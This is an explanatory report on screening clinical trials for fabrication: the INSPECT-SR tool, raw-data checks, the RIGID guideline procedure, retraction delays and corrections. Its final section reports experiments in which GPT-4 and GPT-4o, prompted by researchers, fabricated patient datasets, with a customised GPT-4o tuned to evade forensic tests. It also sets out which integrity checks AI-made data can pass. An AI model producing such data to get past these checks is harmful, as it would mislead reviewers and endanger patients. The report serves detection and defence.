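Between October 2024 and February 2025, 40 people who appraise trials as part of their work tried the draft and completed a survey. They took a median of 45 minutes per trial, and the middle half of the times ran from 27 to 74 minutes. At the median, two assessors who each appraised all 20 trials in a review would need a combined 30 hours, and the middle half of the times gives totals from 18 to about 49 hours.

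The actual time could be more or less than 30 hours. The testers were new to the tool and had only a summary of the guidance, so experienced reviewers should be faster. But the estimate excludes time spent discussing disagreements and writing to investigators, and a few very slow assessments would push the average above the median. Some testers checked every version of a trial's registration and all its supplementary tables. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that reviewers with less time could check only a selection of results for errors, which would save hours but could miss the impossible numbers.

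Twenty-eight of the 40 testers said they would choose to use the tool again, 11 did not know and one would not. Thirty-seven considered their own judgements reasonable, but the survey did not test whether those judgements were correct. The team had invited 148 people, and those who responded may have been the most interested.

The extra thirty hours is a modest addition to a review that takes many months, but it still needs funding. Wilkinson and colleagues ask funders to allow for this time. They also want the results shared so that different teams do not repeat the same investigation, which could save a lot of work because popular trials appear in many reviews.

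### What raw data add

INSPECT-SR needs only published documents. Reviewers who obtain individual participant data can check much more, because a fabricator has to invent realistic patients as well as realistic averages. In real data, for example, taller people tend to weigh more, and a fabricator who fills in each column separately will lose that relationship. If the investigators randomised patients in blocks of four, each successive block should include two patients from each group.

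In 2024 Kylie Hunter and colleagues published the IPD Integrity Tool for checking individual participant data (IPD). Of its 31 items, 13 concern the study as a whole and 18 concern the raw data. The data items include checks of repeated patterns, correlations, the order of allocation, and consistency with the published report. Wilkinson's group is developing INSPECT-IPD, an extension of INSPECT-SR for individual participant data.

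Reviewers can uncover problems in trials by asking investigators for their data. In the meta-analysis *Oral misoprostol (PGE1) vs vaginal dinoprostone (PGE2) for labor induction*, Tan, Au and colleagues (2025) compared two drugs for starting labour. They found 18 trials, obtained data from the investigators of eight, and rejected three of those eight. In one spreadsheet, more than half of the patients had duplicated data. In another, the mothers' ages followed an unlikely distribution and the team could not reproduce the published delivery times. The third had a random number generator in the body mass index column. The team asked all three groups of investigators for an explanation, without success.

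The team used TRACT to assess the ten trials without shared data, and seven passed. An odds ratio above 1 means more vaginal deliveries with misoprostol.

| Trials pooled | Odds ratio for vaginal delivery |
|---|---|
| 5 with acceptable raw data | 0.99 (0.80 to 1.22) |
| Those 5 and the 7 that passed TRACT | 1.08 (0.92 to 1.27) |
| 6 that failed either assessment | 1.34 (1.22 to 1.48) |
| All 18 | 1.19 (1.05 to 1.36) |

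A conventional meta-analysis of all 18 trials would have found a statistically significant advantage for misoprostol, mainly because of the six that failed. Willingness to share data also does not guarantee honesty, since three of the eight groups that shared had serious unexplained problems. Readers could not have detected the use of a random number generator from a published table.

The second example is a fertility treatment. Some clinics put the pregnancy hormone hCG into the womb before transferring an embryo. A Cochrane review found that this raised the chance of pregnancy by about half (risk ratio 1.49), and four later reviews also reported benefits. For *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)* (2026), Zou, Abdallah and colleagues obtained raw data from eight trials and excluded one because of its team's history of retractions. In the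 other seven, with 2,244 participants, hCG made little difference to clinical pregnancy (odds ratio 1.04, 0.83 to 1.31) or live birth (0.99, 0.83 to 1.19).

In 17 trials without shared data, the odds ratio for pregnancy was 1.87 (1.48 to 2.35). All 14 full-text reports without shared data failed TRACT, mostly because of problems with registration, sample size or the main outcome. The paper's abstract extends this finding to every trial without shared data, but the team did not apply TRACT to the seven that existed only as conference abstracts. Those seven must include at least three of the 17 trials in the pregnancy analysis.

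Fabrication could explain the difference between 1.04 and 1.87, but so could publication bias, because the large benefits came mainly from small trials. Either way, the trials with checked data are better evidence, and Zou and colleagues reasonably conclude that clinics should not offer the treatment.

Few review teams could do this routinely. Zou and colleagues emailed unresponsive investigators at least four times and published more than three years after their first search, but obtained data on only 42% of the participants. Tan and colleagues sent up to ten rounds of messages per trial. Some investigators had innocent reasons for not sharing data. One of the hCG investigators had died, and in the labour study a British trials unit held the data but could not get permission to release them.

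### The dispute over strict exclusion

One objection to trustworthiness tools is that reviewers will wrongly reject genuine trials. Some of the strongest warnings come from people who helped build INSPECT-SR. Ian Hussey and Lukas Jung maintain the GRIM calculator that the tool's guidance recommends. In *Trustworthiness assessment tools must be trustworthy* (trustworthy.scientific.claims, 2026), they and Jamie Cummins describe a September 2026 meeting of software developers. They asked at least five developers or teams who used GRIM how their software handled questionnaires with several questions. Most did not know that this mattered, and only one had allowed for it.

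Averaging several ratings for each patient makes more mean scores possible. With 15 patients and one whole-number score each, a mean of 10.48 is impossible. If each patient's score is the average of four whole-number ratings, there are 60 ratings, and a total of 629 gives a mean of 10.48. Software that ignores this would wrongly flag the mean as impossible in an honest trial.

Thresholds are another source of disagreement. Zou and colleagues failed a trial if it had a major concern in any one TRACT domain. Tan and colleagues scored each trial and failed those above 8, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of the five labour trials with acceptable raw data were published before registration became mandatory. Some of these trials could have failed the stricter rule for lack of registration if their investigators had lost the data. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally validated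 TRACT and that some of its judgements are subjective.

Strict rules might also exclude a larger share of honest trials from poorer countries, where a hospital may have no research office to keep ethics documents or staff to answer requests for data. Trials from Egypt, Iran and Thailand were among the seven that passed in the hCG study, so investigators in such countries can meet a demanding standard. Nobody knows, however, how many of the trials that failed were real but poorly documented. Leaving a trial's country out of the checks prevents open prejudice, though demands for paperwork can still disadvantage investigators in poorer countries.

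Supporters, including Wilkinson and colleagues, reply that exclusion is not an accusation of misconduct. This is correct, but it may not comfort an investigator whose trial is listed under "serious concerns" in a published table. It helps if reviewers give specific reasons, because investigators can answer a question about an impossible average more easily than a general suspicion.

A better argument for exclusion is that including false trials can harm patients. Wilkinson and colleagues cite ivermectin and the Fetal Pillow, a device used in caesarean births. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reversed a recommendation on the device after a journal retracted a trial of it. Wilkinson and colleagues note that even the trial's abstract appeared to contain statistical anomalies, so a trustworthiness assessment might have excluded the trial earlier.

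Reviewers cannot realistically wait for journals to act. Meyerowitz-Katz, who helped develop INSPECT-SR, has posted about a hundred public comments on problematic papers. Writing as Health Nerd, he reports that fewer than 10% have led editors to take any action.

Wrongly including a false trial often does more harm than wrongly excluding a genuine one. In the earlier example of four genuine trials with a pooled risk ratio of 1.00, excluding one leaves the estimate unchanged and widens its interval only from 0.82–1.22 to 0.80–1.25. Including the conspicuous false trial lowers the fixed-effect estimate to 0.81 and makes a useless drug appear to save lives. This favours excluding suspect trials when many others are available. The case for exclusion is much weaker when a treatment has only one or two trials, because excluding a genuine one could leave doctors with no evidence.

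Reviewers can also bias the result by excluding honest trials because of their findings. One INSPECT-SR check is whether the outcomes are plausible, and in the trial run it was among the checks most strongly associated with overall concern. Reviewers who expect a treatment to have a small effect may suspect every trial that found a large one, including the genuine ones. Excluding those trials would move the pooled effect towards what the reviewers already believed. It would be safer to have someone who has not seen the outcomes do the other checks first, and to avoid excluding a trial for a surprising effect alone.

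Fabricators can also read INSPECT-SR and could use it to disguise false trials. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the tool to detect and deter many more false trials than it helps people disguise, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how well attempts to evade it would work.

No published study has measured INSPECT-SR's accuracy against known fabrications. Wilkinson and colleagues advise against using retractions as the standard, because whether a journal retracts a paper is partly arbitrary. They are right, but better standards exist for a small number of trials. Reviewers could assess a mixture of proven fabrications, such as DECREASE VI and many of Fujii's trials, and trials whose records independent auditors could verify. Authors' names and retraction notices would have to be removed, so reviewers would skip the first domain, but the results would show how many fabrications they catch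 with the other 18 checks and how many honest trials they reject.

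## How guideline bodies screen trials and correct recommendations

INSPECT-SR and earlier tools are for systematic reviewers. A guideline panel often starts from finished reviews, and if the reviewers did not assess the trials for trustworthiness, the panel has to do it or accept them unchecked. The quickest check is to look up every trial in the Retraction Watch database. A panel can also apply a trustworthiness tool, write to the investigators, and ask for the pooled effect to be recalculated without the doubtful trials.

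Until recently, guideline panels had no formal procedure for screening trials, according to *Flawed medical studies can end up in doctors’ advice*, by Mousa, Mol and Teede of Monash University in Australia. In 2024 the three and their colleagues published a procedure called Research Integrity in Guidelines and evIDence synthesis (RIGID).

### RIGID step by step

RIGID uses existing checklists of warning signs. The panel appoints an integrity committee of at least five people, with an impartial chair, and two members apply a checklist such as TRACT or RIA. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) and its partners used RIGID for a guideline on premature ovarian insufficiency, in which the ovaries stop working normally before age 40. ESHRE's *Integrity assessments using the Research Integrity in Guidelines and evIDence synthesis (RIGID)* (2024) documents each step.

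| Step | What the panel or committee does | Ovarian insufficiency guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Searches for studies and lists all that fit the guideline's questions | 85 studies |
| Exclude | Removes retracted studies | 1 removed |
| Assess | Two members independently rate the rest as low, moderate or high risk | 31 trials rated: 25 low, 6 moderate |
| Discuss | The whole committee reads the ratings and votes | 2 of the 6 raised to high |
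| Establish contact | Emails the authors of all moderate- and high-risk studies and allows at least two weeks | 1 of 6 replied |
| Re-assess | Includes a study if the answers are satisfactory, holds it as "awaiting classification" if the authors are still engaging, and otherwise leaves it out | 25 included, 1 awaiting, 5 left out |

The committee did not have time to assess all 85 studies. It chose the 32 trials that tested drugs or enrolled women with the condition, including the retracted trial. It checked the other 53 studies only for retraction.

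The committee considered more than each trial's score. Of the seven trials that raised three concerns each on TRACT, it kept five and left out two, both of which had registration problems. But it also kept a trial with four concerns, including a mismatch with its registration. ESHRE published the full table of concerns and votes, so readers and investigators can at least see these decisions and dispute them.

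Under RIGID, panels exclude a moderate-risk trial if its authors do not reply. The ovarian insufficiency guideline excluded three such trials because their authors did not answer within two months, and a fourth is still awaiting classification because its authors replied once and then stopped. Mousa and colleagues acknowledge that panels may exclude valid research in this way. A panel with a deadline cannot wait indefinitely, but it could publish results with and without the moderate-risk trials, as INSPECT-SR users do for trials that raise some concerns.

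### The guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome

The Monash group developed RIGID alongside the 2023 international guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome. For the recommendations on infertility treatment, the panel found 101 studies and excluded 45 because of concerns about integrity. Only three authors replied to the panel's questions. The often quoted 45% is therefore the share of infertility studies excluded, although *World-first international guidelines weed out potentially critical scientific fraud*, an announcement from the group's research centre, MCHRI, gives it as the figure for the whole guideline.

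Mousa and colleagues argue that the 45 studies could have shaped the recommendations, but they do not identify any recommendation that changed. Testing this would require repeating the meta-analyses with those studies included and asking the panel what it would then have advised. Without that comparison, readers can use the 45% figure to judge how strict the screening was, but not how much it protected patients.

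Trials that pass integrity checks can still be weak. *Inositol for Polycystic Ovary Syndrome*, a review of a dietary supplement for the same guideline, applied the RIGID checks and found that most of the remaining trials were small and at high risk of bias. Panels therefore need to use GRADE as well.

*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes two other cases in which recommendations did change. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had recommended levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, for infertile women with mildly underactive thyroids. It reversed this advice after excluding one trial, which the journal had corrected but not retracted. The advice on the Fetal Pillow changed only after the retraction, which came five years after the first concerns. Other panels could follow the American society and exclude a trial without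 waiting for a journal to retract it.

### What guideline bodies require

RIGID is voluntary for guideline panels. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council gave it a kind of official endorsement by approving the polycystic ovary syndrome guideline, which used RIGID, but other panels don't have to follow. In 2025, before INSPECT-SR appeared in the *BMJ*, Mousa and colleagues wrote that most tools for developing guidelines, including WHO's, assess the quality of a study's methods but not its integrity. Panels that rely on recent Cochrane reviews get some protection whatever their own rules are, because Cochrane has a policy on problematic studies.

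So far, panels have used RIGID for guidelines in women's health, where Mol and colleagues have spent years looking for suspect trials. Four of the five committee members for the ovarian insufficiency guideline also worked at Monash. Use by an unconnected panel in a specialty such as cardiology would be a better test of how practical the procedure is.

### How long journals take

Guideline panels can wait years for a journal to retract a false trial. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the median delay from publication to retraction was 21.3 months, but for a quarter of the trials it was more than seven years. These figures leave out false trials that journals never retract.

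Mol's team instead measured how long journals took to reach a decision after a complaint. Between November 2017 and April 2024, it reported 891 suspect papers, more than half of them randomised trials, to 206 journals. By the end of that period, the journals had decided on 263 (30%). They retracted 152, issued expressions of concern for 75, corrected 6 and took no action on 30. The estimated median time to a decision, accounting for complaints still pending, was 38 months, and journals decided on only 13% within a year.

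The delay varied widely. The *European Journal of Contraception & Reproductive Health Care*, which settled the largest share of its cases, took a median of 22 months and retracted 18 papers. The publisher Karger took 7 months, though it had only nine papers to consider. Elsevier had 204 papers and took 42 months. In 2023 a British parliamentary committee recommended that publishers respond within two months. According to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, COPE sets no deadline and advises journals to refer concerns to the authors' own institution, which has an interest in finding nothing wrong.

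Most of the decisions confirmed the team's concerns, but journals may have settled the clearest cases first, so the pending papers could include more genuine ones. If someone complains about a trial on the day a guideline panel starts work, the journal will probably still not have decided three years later. An early expression of concern, which Mol's team recommends, would at least warn the panel while the journal decides.

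### A randomised trial of email alerts

Once a journal retracts a trial, somebody has to correct the reviews and guidelines that used it. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested whether telling their authors would help, using 27 retracted trials by Yoshihiro Sato's group. They found 88 publications, including 18 guidelines or position statements, that had used at least one of the trials as evidence and showed no awareness of the retractions.

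Two assessors judged that removing the retracted trials would probably change the findings of 45 of the 88 publications, 39 of them substantially. For each publication, the team then chose at random whether to email only the contact author or up to three authors, and whether to copy in the journal's editor. Each email listed the retracted trials and included a marked copy of the publication. The team sent up to three emails, a month apart, and followed the publications for a year.

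Two publications dropped out because their journal or guideline body had already acted. For the other 86, the results were as follows.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Any reply | 44 of 86 (51%) |
| Reply when the team emailed up to three authors | 26 of 41 (63%) |
| Reply when the team emailed one author | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Public notice, letter or retraction within a year | 9 of 86 (10%) |

Writing to more authors brought more replies (P = 0.03) but no more corrections. Copying in the editor made no difference to either. Authors were no more likely to act when the assessors expected a substantial change. A year later, only four of the 39 most seriously affected publications had alerted their readers. Five of the nine corrections were not linked to the original publication, so its readers would not have seen them there.

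The replies help explain why so little happened. Twelve authors or teams thought the retractions had little or no effect, although the assessors had expected a substantial change in three of those cases. Five considered their publication too old to bother with, but people were still citing four of them. Three lacked the resources to repeat the analysis. Four already knew about the retractions but had told nobody. The contact author of a guideline with more than 1,500 citations asked only to be removed from the mailing list.

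Every publication in the trial received an alert, so the results cannot show how many authors would have acted without one. No author mentioned a correction planned before the email arrived, which suggests that the emails had some effect. With only nine corrections, the trial was also too small to detect modest differences between the groups. People who had exposed Sato's work judged which findings would change, though the two assessors agreed well. Avenell and colleagues concluded that journals should visibly mark affected reviews and guidelines until the authors resolve the problem. This seems a better default because the warning would not depend on the authors' cooperation.

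### The source of the 5% figure

In the email trial, 10% of the publications received some kind of correction. Articles on this subject often state that only about 5% of affected reviews are ever corrected, and Mo and colleagues, for example, cite that trial as the source. The 5% figure appears there only in the discussion, as a result from another study.

In a February 2022 preprint, Kataoka and colleagues found that 6 of 130 reviews (5%) and 2 of 18 guidelines (11%) had corrected their results after a journal retracted a trial they had used. These corrections came a median of 962 days after the retraction. The final version, *Retracted randomized controlled trials were cited and not corrected in systematic reviews* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2022), covered more publications and found 5% for both reviews and guidelines. *Retracted papers are used in clinical guidelines*, a popular account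 from the vaccine alliance Gavi, correctly reports this as less than one in 20.

| Publications | Corrected or retracted |
|---|---|
| Reviews that used a trial before its retraction | 9 of 196 (5%) |
| Guidelines that used a trial before its retraction | 2 of 43 (5%) |
| Reviews and guidelines that used an already retracted trial without caution | 0 of 127 |
| Reviews and guidelines whose authors received an email alert | 9 of 86 (10%) |
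| Reviews in the 25 most cited medical journals | 11 of 61 (18%) |

The first three rows, from Kataoka's final version, total 11 of 366, or 3%, so the usual figure is slightly too high. Avenell's emails had also prompted three of the eight corrections in the preprint. Excluding those three, about 3% of the reviews and guidelines in that group were corrected.

The last row, from the study of leading journals that Prescrire reported, shows that the rate can be higher where editors have more resources. Some of the uncorrected reviews would have reached the same conclusion without the retracted trial, so none of these figures is a failure rate. But readers of those reviews can't tell that the conclusion still holds unless someone publishes a note.

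### When editors should retract a review

In 2019 COPE advised only that reviews relying on retracted articles "may themselves need to be corrected or retracted". Bero states COPE's advice more firmly, saying that editors should retract a systematic review if retracted or corrected studies mean they no longer have confidence in its results and conclusions. Journals sometimes do this. One retracted a meta-analysis of bone drugs after stroke and in Parkinson's disease because its findings depended entirely on retracted trials. Another retracted a meta-analysis of sildenafil in pregnancy, but only five years after publication, when it already had 52 citations.

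Cochrane's flowchart breaks the decision into questions. The right-hand column applies them to the made-up drug from the first section, assuming a journal retracts trial A.

| Question | Answer for the made-up drug |
|---|---|
| Did the reviewers include the retracted study in the review? | Yes |
| Does any other included study have a retraction or an expression of concern? | No |
| How much did the retracted study contribute? | 1,000 of 1,900 patients and 46% of the weight |
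| Is it in a meta-analysis, and does removing it change the effect estimate or its variability? | The risk ratio changes from 0.73 (0.59 to 0.90) to 1.00 (0.75 to 1.34) |
| Does the certainty of the evidence change without it? | It probably falls, because the new interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm |

Cochrane would have to update or retract the review, not just add an editorial note, because the review's main conclusion is no longer supported. A note would be enough if trial A had contributed 2% of the weight and the result had stayed the same.

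The first of three difficulties Bero names is that review authors may lack the time or the will to work through the questions. The replies to Avenell's emails confirm this. One Cochrane group asks authors to return a revised review within six weeks, but few journals have that much influence over people who published with them years ago.

The flowchart also treats all retractions alike, whether or not the data were false. This keeps the procedure simple and spares editors from interpreting vague retraction notices, but it also creates some unnecessary work.

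The third difficulty is where to set the thresholds. In the vitamin K meta-analysis, removing Sato's trials barely moved the estimate but made it far less precise. An editor would have left the review alone if judging by the direction of the effect, but asked for a new conclusion if judging by the confidence interval. Reviews without a meta-analysis have no pooled estimate to recalculate.

### Why guidelines are harder to correct

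COPE's advice is for journals, and a guideline may exist only as a document on an agency's website. The larger problem is finding the affected recommendations, because no general database records which trials support each one. A guideline usually cites a review, and the review cites the trials, so software that checks the guideline's reference list for retractions won't detect a retracted trial. To identify the 157 guideline documents in their study, Xu and colleagues had to search by the topic of each distorted review and check two guideline databases by hand.

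By August 2021, guidelines and position statements had cited the 88 publications in the email trial 213 times. To correct all the advice based on Sato's trials, someone would have to read each of those documents to see whether it used the affected findings.

After removing a trial from a review, the authors can recalculate the result in an afternoon. A guideline panel, however, has to decide again whether the benefits outweigh the harms and costs, which means reconvening people who may have dispersed. Only half of the 18 guideline groups in the email trial replied. Most panels revisit their advice when they write the next edition, which can be many years later. The 2015 ovarian insufficiency guideline, for instance, was not replaced for nine years.

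### Living guidelines

A living guideline has a standing panel that revises individual recommendations as evidence appears, without waiting for a new edition. WHO used this format for its advice on Covid-19 drugs. The panel keeps its data and analyses ready for the next update, so it can remove a retracted trial and see the effect almost immediately. It also knows which trials support each of its recommendations.

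Living guidelines do not guarantee that anyone looks for retractions. Their searches are designed to find new trials, and a retraction changes the status of an old one, so the panel has to recheck every included trial at each update. A panel that updates its advice within weeks can also adopt a fabricated result before outsiders have examined it, as some reviewers did with Elgazzar's ivermectin preprint.

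Living guidelines suit a few important, fast-moving topics better than the thousands of others, because keeping a panel and its reviewers permanently at work is expensive. For the other topics, Mo and colleagues suggest that guideline developers maintain some way of updating a recommendation when a review behind it is found to have serious problems. Publishing a list of the trials behind each recommendation would be a first step that takes little work, since anyone could then compare the list with retraction records. It would not help with the many suspect trials that no journal has retracted. Even a living panel has to assess those trials itself and be willing to act before the journal does, as the American fertility society was.

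## Fabricated trials made with language models, 2023 to 2026

Reviewers, editors and guideline panels have caught many fabricated trials because of careless mistakes, such as copied blocks of patient data or impossible averages. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a trial report and generate the patient data behind it, which could make fabricated trials more numerous, harder to recognise, or both. Researchers have directly tested how convincing the invented data look, but the evidence on the number of fabricated trials is mostly indirect.

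### The GPT-4 eye-surgery dataset

In November 2023 the Italian researchers Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, had fabricated a clinical trial at their request. The imaginary patients had keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea, and had received either a transplant that replaces all the damaged layers of the cornea or a partial one that leaves the innermost layer in place. The researchers asked for data that favoured the partial transplant, and GPT-4 produced data for 300 patients that showed better vision and corneal shape after that operation. A real trial with 77 patients, published in 2010, found similar results for the two operations for up to two years.

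Giannaccare told *Nature* that anyone could create such a dataset in a few minutes. The journal's news team asked Jack Wilkinson, who leads the INSPECT-SR project, and Zewen Lu to examine the file. According to the news story, republished as AI Scholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), many patients had names that did not match their recorded sex. Measurements from before and after the operation did not correlate, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8. The corneal imaging values passed a similar digit check. Wilkinson thought the dataset would look real to an untrained eye and was more convincing than those he had seen from earlier models.

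Matthias Wjst obtained the same file and, using a quick script, found seven flaws that he listed in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* For example, the file had no missing values, and surgeons had supposedly performed planned operations at weekends. But Wjst did not expect vision before and after a transplant to be closely related, so he would not have counted the lack of a close relationship against the data.

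Most of these faults would not have been visible in a journal article, which reports averages rather than the names, ages or operation dates of individual patients. Even when investigators share raw data, they usually remove names first. Experts exposed GPT-4's data by inspecting the whole file, which systematic reviewers rarely have.

### Tests on later datasets

In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in November 2024 with a newer model, GPT-4o. The default version produced 12 datasets for three imaginary eye studies, which failed 103 of 304 forensic tests (33.9%). The most common faults were mismatched names, weekend visits and very weak correlations, with 12 of each. The team then customised the model with detailed instructions for avoiding detection. The customised version's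 12 datasets failed only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%), and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

The paper reports the improvement as 29.3%, the difference between the two percentages. In relative terms, the customised version produced 86% fewer faults. Its failure rate was also close to the 5% false-alarm rate of a conventional statistical test on genuine data, although not all the tests were of this kind.

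The setting favoured the model because the same team found the faults, wrote the instructions and repeated the tests. Different examiners might have caught more of the 12 datasets. But fabricators can also read the published tests. Bernd Pulverer, chief editor of *EMBO Reports*, had warned in the *Nature* story that people could easily use AI to get around a screening method once they knew what it looked for, and the 2025 results support this.

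Another team used GPT-4o to generate openly synthetic records of 6,166 surgical patients for research. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* (2025) reports that the file was complete, with plausible ranges and a correctly calculated body mass index for every patient. The averages were less realistic. Heights ran from 150 to 199 cm with a mean of 174.5, and ages from 18 to 89 with a mean of 53.5, so both means fell at the midpoint of the range. The means for operation time and weight were also close to the midpoint. This suggests that the model spread values about evenly across each range, whereas real heights cluster around the average.

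Both studies used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do. No comparable test of a 2026 model seems to have been published. It would be prudent to assume that data from a 2026 model would pass the same checks at least as often as GPT-4o's did.

Specialist knowledge might still expose some invented data. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026), a paper on AI-generated measurements in the physical sciences, describes a physically impossible dataset with plausible statistics. Medicine offers fewer chances to catch this kind of error, because no physical law determines whether a drug prevents 10% or 20% of deaths.

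### AI-assisted writing is not fabrication

Signs of AI in a paper's prose are almost useless as evidence of fraud, because most researchers now use AI to write. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed 1.19 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They tracked 379 words, such as "delves" and "potential", that became more common after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If a share *q* of papers contains a word, and the trend before ChatGPT predicts a share *p*, the proportion of papers with AI-assisted text is at least

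$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts instead of the expected 33%, so AI had helped with at least 25% of abstracts. Combining many such words raises the minimum, and in simulations the combined estimate came within two percentage points of the true value. The combined estimate for full papers from December 2025 was 89%. The method assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, though some may have picked up these words from AI. But surveys of researchers also show high AI use.

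Much of this is probably help with English. In 2025 the estimate was 72% for papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, and 37% for papers from other countries. A reviewer who treated AI-style prose as a warning sign would suspect nearly nine papers in ten, and would disproportionately suspect authors writing in a second language.

References to papers that do not exist are a better sign of carelessness. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to the *Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them.

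| Publication date | Papers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with invented references rose about tenfold, with the sharpest increase in mid-2024. In a sample that three people checked by hand, 91% of the references flagged as invented really were. The team did not measure how many invented references its software missed, and it could not determine whether a paper mill, a dishonest author or careless use of AI was responsible.

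Careless use of language models could easily explain many invented references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues asked models without web search to supply missing references. The five models released in 2026 invented 35.3% of their answers. An honest researcher who trusts such an answer ends up with a false reference in a paper about real patients. Some invented references have reached systematic reviews, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. They damage a review's credibility, but reviewers cannot include an invented trial in a meta-analysis if it has no report to take numbers from.

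The audit detected invented references in one paper in 277, or 0.36%. Even if AI caused all of them, fewer than one in 200 papers with AI-assisted text would contain an invented reference.

It is harder to establish whether anyone has published a trial with data made by AI. In July 2026, Mo and colleagues treated synthetic trials that evade the usual warning signs as a future possibility and did not name a published case. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a convincing AI-made trial would attract little suspicion. Even if investigators proved that its patients were imaginary, they might not be able to tell from the spreadsheet whether a person or a model had invented them.

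### Growth of paper mills and formulaic papers

The best-known figures on the growth of scientific fraud come from *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (*PNAS*, 2025). Its first author summarises them in a blog post, *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025). The team combined dozens of lists of articles that experts considered likely products of paper mills, then compared the growth in the number of these articles with the growth of retractions and of science as a whole. The last column below shows how much each would grow in six years if these rates continued.

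| | Time to double | Growth in six years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill articles per year | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Retracted articles per year | 3 to 4 years | 3- to 4-fold |
| All scientific articles per year | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

Mo and colleagues cite a similar growth rate for retractions, 22% a year between 2000 and 2022, which means doubling about every three and a half years. Richardson expects journals to retract only about one in four paper-mill articles. According to The New York Times (2025), the team also estimated that there may be 100 times as many such articles as anyone has identified.

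These figures are uncertain because experts have searched some fields and years more thoroughly than others, as Richardson acknowledges, and because there is no standard definition of a paper mill. Mills were well established before ChatGPT, so AI did not start this growth. Most of the suspected articles are probably not clinical trials. Richardson thinks that mills prefer fields where they can quickly produce plausible manuscripts by swapping new elements into a template.

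Papers that analyse open health databases fit this description. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used NHANES, a large American survey of health and nutrition, to link a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Twenty-eight papers each linked a measure or habit, nearly always a different one, to depression. Only 13 of those 28 links remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of links tested.

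In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) then searched for similar surges in 36 databases. They found nine, for which the annual number of papers rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than expected from the earlier trend. Papers on genomics, the comparison group, increased only 1.4-fold.

Spick and colleagues attribute much of the surge to paper mills and AI-assisted templates. The timing only partly supports this, because the number of NHANES papers had already jumped from about four to 33 in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of that year. Free software that downloads and analyses the survey data probably helped too. An excess over a forecast also includes honest papers.

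These papers describe real people, however poor the analysis, and a review limited to randomised trials would exclude them. Their main relevance to trials is that they show how fast output can grow when both data and text become easy to produce. Until recently, someone fabricating a trial could produce only the text easily.

### Which INSPECT-SR checks AI can satisfy

The 21 checks in INSPECT-SR were designed for all false trials, whether people or AI made them. Some test whether a trial's documents agree with each other and look plausible, and AI makes these checks much easier to pass. Others depend on records kept by someone outside the trial, such as the dates in a registry.

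| What the check depends on | Checks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the trial's own documents | Agreement between registration and paper; duplicated or unsuitable text; manipulated or duplicated figures; all 11 checks on results | 14 |
| Records outside the authors' control | Retraction; other notices on the trial; notices on the team's other studies; ethics approval; registration date | 5 |
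| Either, depending on how far the reviewer goes | Plausible recruitment; methods that match the team's resources | 2 |

The coherence checks include GRIM and most of the other calculations that exposed earlier fabricators. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-made tables, notes that GRIM and statcheck were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model. AI-made images are also hard to detect. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) describes a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-made ones. Experts were right 40% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The survey came from materials science, and many trial reports contain only simple charts, which are even easier to fake.

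The five checks on outside records vary in strength. Three of them look for retractions and other notices, so a new trial by authors with no earlier notices passes them automatically. These three work well against a prolific fabricator like Boldt, but hardly at all against a paper mill that sells each article to different customers.

The other two checks, trial registration and ethics approval, are more demanding. A registry dates its own entries, so a trial invented today cannot be given a registration date from two years ago. AI can write the registration in seconds, but the fabricator still has to wait until enough time has passed for the trial to seem plausible. An ethics approval number is easy to make up, so finding one in a paper proves little. The check is much stronger if the reviewer asks the committee whether it approved the trial.

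Detecting fabricated recruitment also depends on the reviewer. A language model can suggest a believable number of patients for a hospital of a given size, but a reviewer could ask the hospital whether it took part in the trial.

None of the 21 checks requires anyone to see patient records, which would be the most conclusive evidence. Wjst noted that a commission investigating the GPT-4 trial would find no registry entry and no backup of the data. Boldt's hospital could check its own albumin supplies, and a better-written paper would not have changed what it found. But reviewers have no right to inspect a hospital's records, so they need help from universities, ethics committees or regulators.

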